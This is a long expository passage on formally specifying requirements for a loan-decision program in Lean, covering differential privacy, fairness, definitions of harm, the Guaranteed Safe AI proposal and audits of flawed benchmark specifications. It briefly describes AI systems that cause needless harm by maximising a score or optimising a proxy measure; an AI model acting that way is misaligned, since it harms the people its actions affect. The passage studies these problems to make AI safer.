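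```lean
def PureDP (m : Mechanism T U) (ε : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l₁ l₂ : List T, Neighbour l₁ l₂ → ∀ S : Set U,
    prob m l₁ S / prob m l₂ S ≤ ENNReal.ofReal (Real.exp ε)
```

This is the formula above with one side divided by the other, so the definition has to handle division by zero. Suppose a program publishes the whole database. The output it produces from `l₁` has probability 1 when the input is `l₁` and 0 when the input is `l₂`, so the ratio is 1/0. SampCert uses a number type that includes infinity, in which 1/0 is infinite, so the predicate correctly rejects the program. With Lean's ordinary real numbers, 1/0 is 0, and the same predicate would accept it.

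The bank adds random noise to a count, such as the number of customers in arrears, before publishing it. Adding or removing one customer changes the count by at most 1. The library draws the noise from a discrete Laplace distribution, in which each step a value lies further from the centre divides its probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is e^ε, moving the centre by 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The Lean proof of the general version takes close to 100 lines.

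The running program must also generate the noise correctly. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make a result possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which breaks the guarantee. SampCert avoids this by using whole numbers and exact fractions, and it includes proofs that its samplers follow the intended distributions. The deployed code still relies on a source of uniformly random bytes and on a small translator from Lean.

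SampCert also has to account for competing definitions of privacy. One popular relaxation, approximate differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula. De Medeiros and colleagues note that a program that publishes the entire database with probability δ can satisfy this definition. They wrote a short list of axioms shared by several definitions and proved results from them. Their privacy proof for histograms takes fewer than 50 lines and covers any definition that meets the axioms.

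Somebody must also decide what counts as one record. If each row holds a single transaction, then ε = 0.1 protects one transaction well. For a customer with 500 transactions, it only guarantees that probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^50, which is effectively no protection. The value of ε is another choice, which Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls "a social question". Privacy losses add up across studies, so ten studies with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000.

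### The smoker's insurance

Dwork tells a parable about Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up whether or not her own record was in the study.

Suppose the study has ε = 0.01, and with Mary's record it reports the link with probability 95%. Without her record, the probability would lie between about 94% and 96%. If the report raises her premium from £400 to £600, she will almost certainly pay the extra £200 whatever she decides about taking part. The guarantee holds, and Mary is worse off than if nobody had done the study. (She may also be better off in another way, since Dwork has her join a programme to stop smoking.)

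Differential privacy does limit what happens to Mary, and no one needs a world model to prove it:

1. Let w be any function that turns the published result into what happens to her, including how insurers react.
2. Choose any event, such as "her premium rises", and let S be the set of published results that lead to it.
3. The probability of the event is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] if she takes part and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] if she does not.
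4. By the definition, these differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

Because the function w was arbitrary, the process property implies an outcome property for every world model. Dwork and Roth extend this to a person's expected welfare, whatever she cares about. The argument assumes that her record affects the world only through the published result, so it would not apply if the bank also sold the record to her insurer.

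The guarantee limits the effect of Mary's participation, but her complaint is about the effect of the study itself. Dwork argues that Mary was harmed by the finding and not by taking part. This division of responsibility is sensible because no rule could prevent harm from findings without also preventing the findings.

Differential privacy may not cover everything people mean by privacy. Suppose a study shows that smokers have a recognisable pattern of card payments. An insurer could then work out that a customer smokes even if she has told nobody and was never in the study. Dwork and Roth don't count this as a privacy violation, because the study would have found the same pattern whether or not she took part, but the customer might well disagree. Dwork herself describes privacy as "a charged term meaning different things to different people", and differential privacy is a widely accepted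 definition of one part of it.

### What each kind of check can miss

Process properties have strong practical advantages. The bank controls which letters it sends, but not whether a borrower's employer closes. If a refusal without a review appears in the log, the component that sends letters has failed, and the bank can find out who was responsible. But if a borrower defaults, the cause could be the program, the interest rate, the economy or bad luck. An auditor can also check the process today, while the outcome of a mortgage may take 20 years to become clear. Rawls sees a similar advantage in pure procedural justice, because nobody has to keep track of everyone's changing circumstances.

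People also care about process for its own sake. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in law, medicine and economics which found that people accept bad news more willingly if they believe the process was fair. This is a little worrying, since a procedure that looks fair could make people accept results they ought to challenge.

Naudts and Vedder argue that AI systems satisfy purely procedural standards too easily. Software applies rules consistently almost by nature. A system that fines every speeding driver is consistent, even when it fines someone rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital. Requiring a rational justification isn't much stricter, because data analysis can find a correlation that makes nearly any attribute look relevant. A lender could meet both standards and still keep refusing loans to the same disadvantaged group.

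Checking only results has the opposite weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that two models can make predictions with identical distributions while judging different groups by different criteria. For example, an audit of approval rates would find nothing wrong with the program that approved men from one postcode and women from the other.

A predicate can also fail to constrain the process it is supposed to govern. In Lean, two functions that return the same output for every input are equal, so no predicate on `Applicant → Decision` can distinguish them. If the bank cares how the program reaches its decisions, the system model has to include the intermediate steps.

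A sensible bank would prove what it can about the process and measure the results as they come in. Naudts and Vedder describe the relationship between process and outcome as reciprocal, because people judge a procedure partly by its results and redesign it when those results are bad.

### Equality between people

Some philosophers think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about who gets what. On this view, known as relational equality, a society is unequal if some people can look down on others or order them about, even if money and jobs are evenly spread. In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) write that relational equality "cannot be accomplished through formal modeling alone".

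Fish and Stark's evidence is a model of a job market in which a firm offers a candidate only low wages because it believes that other firms would treat the candidate badly too. The candidate is as productive as anyone else, and the firm has no personal dislike of them. The firm's belief can be false and still persist, because this kind of equilibrium requires people to be right only about moves that actually happen. Fish and Stark show that such a market can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness.

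A formal model can also exclude people before anyone writes a predicate. Naudts and Vedder mention airport body scanners that are designed as if everybody were either a man or a woman, and so fail to recognise some travellers. The bank's `Sex` type has the same two values. An applicant who is neither cannot enter an accurate record, and none of the bank's theorems describes how the program treats such a person. The bank can easily add a third value, but a proof assistant does not detect that one is missing, so somebody has to notice the problem or hear about it from a person it affects.

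Formal work on relational equality can still be useful, and Fish and Stark do some themselves, though they regard it as necessary but not sufficient. They don't try to define relational equality, but they define "blatant" unfairness, which covers the most extreme cases, including their job market. A predicate like this can be useful even if people never agree on a full definition, because it can show that a system is unfair, though it can't certify that one is fair. So far, theirs applies only to games in which everybody knows the rules and the payoffs, and people applying for jobs or loans rarely know them.

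## Harm and other effects on the world

Of the five requirements, only R5, that the system does not harm applicants, needs a world model. Suppose the bank refuses a courier a loan to repair her van, and her business fails. Whether the refusal harmed her depends on what would have happened if the bank had approved the loan, and how good or bad that would have been for her. It also depends on whether getting the loan is the right comparison, since few people think a bank harms everyone it doesn't lend to.

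A predicate for harm therefore needs a causal model, a measure of well-being and a default. Once somebody has supplied all three, the definition is short:

```lean
def harm (world : Decision → Person → Outcome)
    (wellbeing : Outcome → ℚ) (base d : Decision)
    (p : Person) : ℚ :=
  max 0 (wellbeing (world base p) - wellbeing (world d p))
```

The function `world` is the causal model. It takes a decision and a person and returns what happens to that person. A `Person` includes everything the decision does not influence, such as whether her biggest customer is about to go bankrupt. The harm is how much better off she would have been under the default decision, `base`, or zero if she would not have been better off.

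This is a simple case of the definition in Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with an explicit default, because doing nothing is not always the right comparison. When it is uncertain what would have happened, they average the harm over the possibilities.

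The choice of default affects which programs satisfy R5. If the default is refusal, refusing someone never counts as harm, because the definition compares refusal with itself. A program that refuses everybody then satisfies R5. If the default is approval, a program that approves everybody satisfies R5, even if some borrowers lose their homes.

Requiring zero harm for every person is also too strict. The program decides using only an applicant's record, and two people with identical records can have different futures. If the program approves both and one later loses her job and defaults on the loan, the approval harms her when harm is measured against refusal. Almost any lending would violate the requirement, so a usable version of R5 has to limit the average harm instead.

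### Two drugs with the same survival rate

The bank might hope to avoid causal models by simply counting bad outcomes. Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why this misses something. Half the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of the others and does nothing to anybody else. Drug B cures 80% of all patients but kills the remaining 20%, through an allergic reaction. The results for 100 patients are:

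| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered anyway, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have recovered anyway, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died anyway, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

Of 100 patients, 80 survive with either drug, compared with 50 without treatment. But drug B kills 10 people who would have recovered untreated, while drug A kills none. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the average harm is 0 for drug A and 0.1 for drug B. Drug B also saves 40 people who would have died untreated, compared with 30 for drug A, so the benefit minus the harm is the same for both.

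Richens and colleagues get these figures from a causal model with three independent facts about each patient. It is easy to write in Lean:

```lean
structure Patient where
  robust    : Bool
  resistant : Bool
  allergic  : Bool

def untreated (p : Patient) : Bool := p.robust
def drugA (p : Patient) : Bool := p.robust || !p.resistant
def drugB (p : Patient) : Bool := !p.allergic

theorem drugA_harmless (p : Patient) (h : untreated p = true) :
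    drugA p = true := by
  simp [untreated] at h
  simp [drugA, h]
```

By the theorem, anyone who would survive untreated also survives on drug A. This is false for drug B, because a patient who is both robust and allergic is a counterexample.

The figure of 10 deaths depends on the allergy being independent of robustness. Drug B would harm nobody if the allergy occurred only in people who would have died anyway, and would kill 20 in 100 patients if it occurred only in people who would have recovered. In every case, a clinical trial would show 50% survival without the drug and 80% with it. As with counterfactual fairness, the data cannot show which causal model is right, but they limit the harm to between 0 and 20 in 100.

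The difference matters for any AI system that chooses actions by maximising a score. Richens and colleagues prove that if the score depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it causes needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would do at least as much good on average with less harm. The result holds under mild conditions, even if the system is retrained in the new environment. They propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the score.

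In one example, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty. It may even cancel the investment, because its score doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm enough, with Alice's original investment as the default, makes the clever trade.

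They also apply the definition to data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and the drug's average benefit by only 2%.

### A heart attack and a cannonball

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened gives the wrong answer about harm in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would therefore have been no better off without the heart attack, so by this comparison it did not harm him.

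Beckers and colleagues define harm through causation instead. An event harms a person if:

- the person's actual well-being is below a default level; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation is to replace the event with the alternative and check whether the outcome changes, and other facts may be held fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default level is that of being alive.

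Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only some of an action's effects. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so when they consider what would have happened if Alice had left the clubs alone, Eve still doesn't steal them and Bob keeps them. But the modeller has to decide which effects to ignore, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom.

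The causal definition gives less freedom here, and Richens and colleagues reply with a case where it gives the wrong result. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way, so the officer's decision makes no difference. But the first sharpshooter did not shoot. If we hold that fixed and imagine a rescue, neither sharpshooter shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer harmed him under the causal definition.

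Beckers and colleagues also define a stricter kind of harm, which requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. This doesn't help with the soldier, since a rescue attempt would also have ended in his death, which is no worse. It does help with another of their cases, in which a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring Bob, who is inside. Doing nothing would have injured him more. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options to include in the model, and the mathematics does not settle that disagreement.

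### Failing to help

A definition of harm should also distinguish hurting people from failing to help them. For example, suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him.

Both definitions give the right answer if somebody chooses a suitable default. Beckers and colleagues set the default level at not having the clubs, so Robin is not below it. Richens and colleagues treat Batman keeping the clubs as the default action. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default might reasonably change, and so would the verdict. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. They would say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not in many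 European countries, even though the actions, consequences and preferences can be identical in both places.

Here are the verdicts side by side:

| Case | Simple comparison | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack before the cannonball | No harm | Harm | Harm, if only direct effects count |
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | Harm | No harm, if the default is no clubs | No harm, if the default is keeping them |
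| Officer lets the soldier drown | No harm | Harm | No harm, if all effects count |

The definitions also give different results for the two drugs. Beckers and colleagues allow any available option to serve as the alternative. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die on drug A, 16 are not allergic to drug B and would have lived on it. If the default level is survival, drug A harmed those 16. Of the 20 who die on drug B, 16 would have lived on drug A. The drugs therefore harm equal numbers of people, and the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture disappears. The difference returns if the model compares each drug only with no treatment.

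Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm can state exactly where they disagree. That seems right, but the flexibility also means that a proof of R5 is only as convincing as its default. An applicant who met all the bank's published criteria can reasonably compare her refusal with getting the loan. Someone who never qualified has a weaker claim to that comparison, and a regulator may want a different default for each applicant.

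### The claim that harm cannot be fully specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all situations are harmful and you know nothing about a particular one, you are one bit short of knowing whether it is harmful. Write O for the true verdict and I for the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the true verdict, and the mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The argument is:

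1. The true verdict on harm is external to the specification.
2. So O contains information that is not in I.
3. A complete specification would determine O fully, which means I(O; I) = H(O).
4. This contradicts step 2, so I(O; I) < H(O) for every specification.

Step 3 is correct, but step 2 does not follow from step 1 in any ordinary sense of "external", because a specification can fully capture a standard that comes from outside it. For example, the law defines who counts as an adult independently of the bank's software, but where the law sets the age at 18, the predicate `age ≥ 18` captures the legal rule completely.

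Young could define "external" to mean that some information is always missing. Step 2 would then follow, but step 1 would already assume the conclusion. Mutual information equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known, so the claim in step 2 that some uncertainty remains is the theorem rearranged.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. If half of all situations are harmful, a specification that is right about 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones scores about 0.53. A specification that is wrong about every situation scores 1, because reversing its answers gives the correct ones. A regulator who relied on this ratio could approve a system that calls every harmful action safe.

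The paper's examples are more persuasive. If a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury, doctors may disagree about which choice does less harm. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label such cases. But if they disagree because they mean different things by "harm", there is no single correct verdict that a specification could fail to capture. This is the same problem of contested concepts, and information theory doesn't make it worse. Young labels the paper's later claims as conjectures, including the claim that no finite learning process can capture such a concept.

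### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more careful case against trying to write down human values once and for all. It combines three older philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure. If so, no single numerical score can represent them all.
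- A powerful system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification, and words like "consent" may come to mean something different there.

Each problem has partial solutions, but Spizzirri argues that these solutions undermine one another. For example, designers can keep several values separate instead of adding them into one score. But the system must still favour one value over another when it acts, and data about past choices cannot establish which it should favour.

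The second problem affects the function `wellbeing`, which assigns every outcome a number and therefore ranks any two outcomes. But a requirement does not need a complete ranking. The bank could define harm as leaving someone worse off in at least one of income, housing and health, and better off in none, and make no judgement about mixed cases. The predicate would exclude some harms, but most people would probably agree that the cases it covered were harms.

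The third problem can arise even in lending. An applicant refused by one bank's program can try another lender, but not once every bank uses the same program. A refusal that used to be an inconvenience may then cause her to lose her business. The program's wide adoption has changed the consequences of its decisions, so the old world model is wrong.

For Spizzirri, a specification becomes a trap only when people stop revising it in response to what it governs. He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, and a loan program fits that description. He also acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed specification must fail. The bank should review its definition of harm regularly, and it will need to prove a new theorem whenever it changes the definition.

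### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proving things about outcomes comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers can miss a serious failure. They propose that such systems should come with quantitative guarantees, built from three parts:

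| Part | Its role | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system affects the world | What loans and refusals do to applicants |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Average harm stays below a limit |
| Verifier | Proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model | A proof about `decideLoan` |

Formally, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because people often don't know the right probabilities. For instance, the bank cannot predict next year's unemployment rate, but it could include every rate up to 12% and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, since an accurate model of a person would itself be an advanced AI. However,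 a larger set makes the guarantee harder to prove. If it includes a world in which every borrower defaults, the only program certain to meet the guarantee may be one that refuses every applicant.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. A simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. R2, which requires that no refusal take effect before a review, is at level 5 because it is a process property.

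For harm, they start from the definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. (Halpern is an author of both papers.) They concede that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". They also warn against substituting something easier to measure, because a substitute that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per day, this lower bound over a year is about 69% if ε is 0.1%, and about 99.96% if ε is one in a million. The proof cannot supply the value of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

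### The critics and the DNA machine

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Both use the example of machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a conservative limit. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

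Dickson objects that no adequate model of this kind exists. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced simulations available to him covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of a real body as its starting point. Modeling society is no easier, because proving that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation would require modeling whoever might read it, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. A buyer with a proof about a DNA machine would also have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

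Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He thinks the DNA part of the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He still wants verification to be one approach among several, and he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests whether programs have stated properties.

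Agustin Martinez Suñe, defending the proposal, points out that a specification can contain probabilities, so Dickson is wrong to describe the aim as a failure rate of zero. A guarantee might be that harm occurs less than once in a million uses, though that bound still needs a world model accurate enough to support it.

A better reply is to prove a narrower property. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The proof would need a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. It would not cover a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list, but it could still be very useful, and it avoids most of Dickson's objections.

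They also answer the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them. This is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds's preference for asking directly what could go wrong, since that approach relies on assumptions too, although explicit assumptions can still be false.

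Their other answer is less convincing. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do and every way the world might respond, while a dangerous system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses.

People are the hardest part to model. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions sure to include the real ones. A set containing every possible reaction would qualify, but it would imply that any message from a chatbot might lead someone to do something terrible, so no chatbot could be proved safe.

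### Where the programme stands

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could deliver real economic value in safety-critical work. One part would have developed a general workflow for this, including specialised AI systems, and another would have built the mathematical tools.

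In November 2025 the programme changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand the tools instead. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the workflow. In 2026 Nora Ammann, another author of the original proposal, took over as director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes a mathematical toolkit that the programme will apply to cybersecurity. ARIA has also mentioned microelectronics as a likely early use.

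This choice seems sensible, and it partly supports the critics. In cybersecurity, much of the relevant world is other software, which people can describe exactly. AI systems can now write proofs with millions of lines, so the verifier is a less obvious obstacle than before. But there is still no model of how people respond to a loan, a medicine or a conversation, and better provers do not provide one.

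### What a theorem about harm would look like

If the bank did prove a version of R5, the statement would look something like this:

```lean
∀ w ∈ modelledWorlds,
  averageHarm w wellbeing base decideLoan ≤ limit
```

In words, if the world behaves as modelled, the program does no more harm, as defined, than the limit permits, and the limit can be zero.

The bank needs evidence that the real world is among the `modelledWorlds`. If the bank's assumptions contradict one another, that set is empty and the theorem is vacuous. Choosing `wellbeing`, `base` and `limit` involves value judgements, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. The people affected can at least see what the bank has assumed about them.

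Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a safe backup ready to take over. Suppose the bank's proof covers unemployment of up to 12% and the rate reaches 13%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the bank's customers. Employees may have to decide the applications until somebody proves a new theorem.

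## Checking that a predicate says what was meant

Suppose the bank adds a sixth requirement, that every refused applicant gets a reason, and an engineer writes it in Lean. The formal specification is faithful if it agrees with the requirement. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. A specification is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the requirement allows, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. Someone can prove a wrong program correct against an unsound specification, and a correct program may fail verification against an incomplete one.

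A proof assistant cannot check whether a predicate matches what was meant, because that requires comparing two sets of behaviours and only one has a formal definition. The other comes from an English sentence, or from what somebody had in mind when they wrote it. The engineer could formalise the sentence again and compare the results, but the second specification's faithfulness would be just as uncertain. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) treats faithfulness as an intuitive notion and does not assume that a sentence has only one faithful translation. People have to argue for faithfulness with evidence, as they do for construct validity.

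### An audit of 161 specifications

The CLEVER benchmark tests whether AI systems can write verified programs in Lean. Each of its 161 problems pairs an English description with a human-written reference specification. The system writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem.

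Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran agents based on three newer AI models through the benchmark and found that many of the remaining failures were the benchmark's fault. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be flawed. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. The verdicts came from agents running Claude, but agents running two other models independently flagged 77 of the 81 flawed entries. (The extra entry has a sound specification that relies on a faulty helper function.)

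In 48 of the 80 specifications, the flaw was a recurring mistake in writing Lean. The most common were "and" in place of "if … then" (15 entries), missing brackets (12) and requirements about impossible inputs (7). Another 21 specifications were based on a misinterpretation of the problem.

The proofs often did not reveal the flaws. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the 81 flawed entries. Claude's 34 included 13 of the 17 entries whose flaw weakened the specification, but only 21 of the other 64. This makes sense because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy, while an overly strict one at least causes difficulty when someone tries to prove a program correct.

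Four entries were infeasible for other reasons. One involves the Collatz sequence, and proving any program correct for it would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture.

CLEVER's error rate may be unusually high, but other benchmarks have similar problems. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark whose developers reread their specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated.

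### The slips on the loan example

Here is the new requirement written with the commonest slip, and then correctly:

```lean
def refusedAndReason (f : Applicant → Decision)
    (hasReason : Applicant → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ a, f a = .refuse ∧ hasReason a

def reasonIfRefused (f : Applicant → Decision)
    (hasReason : Applicant → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ a, f a = .refuse → hasReason a
```

The version with `∧` ("and") requires the bank to refuse every applicant and give each a reason, while the version with `→` ("if … then") requires a reason only for the applicants the bank refuses.

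The slip is easy to make because `∧` is correct in a very similar sentence. "Some refused applicant got a reason" is `∃ a, f a = .refuse ∧ hasReason a`. With `→` in place of `∧`, the statement would be true if the bank approved anybody, because an "if … then" statement with a false premise is true.

Missing brackets cause trouble because Lean groups `∧` more tightly than `→`. Suppose the bank wants everyone to get a letter, and wants refused applicants to get a reason as well:

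```lean
∀ a, gotLetter a ∧ f a = .refuse → hasReason a
```

Lean parses this as "if an applicant got a letter and was refused, there was a reason", so a bank that sends no letters satisfies it. The engineer should have put brackets around `f a = .refuse → hasReason a`. A similar mistake in one CLEVER entry, about removing vowels from a text, made an empty text count as a correct answer.

A premise that no applicant can meet makes a requirement vacuous. If the bank's credit scores stop at 999, then `∀ a, score a > 999 → f a = .approve` is true of every program, including one that refuses everybody. The opposite mistake is to demand something of inputs for which it is impossible. Suppose `shortlist n` should return `n` applicants for a quick review:

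```lean
∀ n : Int, (shortlist n).length = n
```

No program can satisfy a specification that requires a list of length `n` for every `n : Int`, because `Int` includes negative numbers and no list has length −1. Two CLEVER entries contain nearly the same error. Adding the premise `0 ≤ n` fixes the specification.

Specifications that nothing satisfies also undermine CLEVER's test of equivalence. The test is to prove that, for every program, the program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. If no program meets either one, this is true whatever they are about:

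```lean
theorem both_impossible
    (P Q : (Applicant → Decision) → Applicant → Prop)
    (hP : ¬ ∃ f, ∀ a, P f a) (hQ : ¬ ∃ f, ∀ a, Q f a) :
    ∀ f, (∀ a, P f a) ↔ (∀ a, Q f a) :=
  fun f => ⟨fun h => (hP ⟨f, h⟩).elim, fun h => (hQ ⟨f, h⟩).elim⟩
```

In the audit, Claude's agents proved two of these empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

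### More than one defensible reading

Thirteen more CLEVER entries have sound reference specifications that no AI-written specification matched, because the English description allows another reading. For example, one problem is to find where a polynomial equals zero. The reference accepts an approximate answer, but the agents required an exact one because the description does not mention approximation.

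Sosso and colleagues tried to solve this by having Claude formalize up to four readings of each problem whose reference specification it had not yet matched. Claude produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference, though many of those references were flawed. Defensible readings differed most often at the edges of the permitted inputs, such as empty lists.

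Bank rules have the same problem. "Refuse applicants with two missed payments" presumably covers someone with three, but an engineer who reads it literally could write `missed a = 2`. The rule also doesn't specify whether payments missed ten years ago count, so someone at the bank has to decide.

### Witnesses and deliberate damage

An easy check is to prove that at least one program satisfies the predicate and at least one does not. This catches predicates that every program satisfies and those that none can. It would not catch `refusedAndReason`, because a bank can satisfy that predicate by refusing everybody with a reason and violate it by approving even one applicant.

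It is better to choose examples whose correct verdict is obvious. A program that approves everybody refuses nobody, so it owes nobody a reason and should pass. Lean can prove that it fails the flawed version:

```lean
example (hasReason : Applicant → Prop) (a : Applicant) :
    ¬ refusedAndReason (fun _ => .approve) hasReason := by
  intro h
  have wrong := (h a).1
  simp at wrong
```

Similarly, the robustness definition that only constant classifiers satisfy would have failed as soon as somebody tried it on a useful classifier.

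Another check is to look for the most trivial program that satisfies the specification. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that is required only to produce output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. But a trivial program doesn't always mean the Lean is wrong. Approving everybody satisfies the English requirement about reasons too, so a bank that doesn't want that program needs to add another requirement.

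An engineer can also test a predicate by deliberately breaking a correct program, for instance by removing the reason from one refusal, and checking that the predicate becomes false. Another useful test is to introduce an error into the specification and see whether the proof still passes. A similar change exposed the weak inequality in the four-fifths proof.

These methods find only the mistakes that somebody thinks to try. Some changes also leave the predicate's meaning the same. For example, `missed a > 2` and `missed a ≥ 3` are equivalent for whole numbers, so we learn nothing if a proof still works after replacing the first with the second.

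### Running a specification on known cases

A specification can be tested on examples, as a program can. Verus-SpecGym does this for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The benchmark contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An AI agent reads each problem in English and writes two predicates, one that defines valid inputs and one that defines correct outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues test these predicates in four ways. They illustrate them with the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting positions from 0 and answering −1 if the number is absent:

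| Test case | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept |
| Invalid input | The list 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted | Reject |
| Correct output | −1, when looking for 24 in the valid list | Accept |
| Wrong output | 3, when looking for 20 in the valid list | Reject |

The last case is the most instructive. Position 3 does contain a 20, so a specification that forgot the word "first" would accept it.

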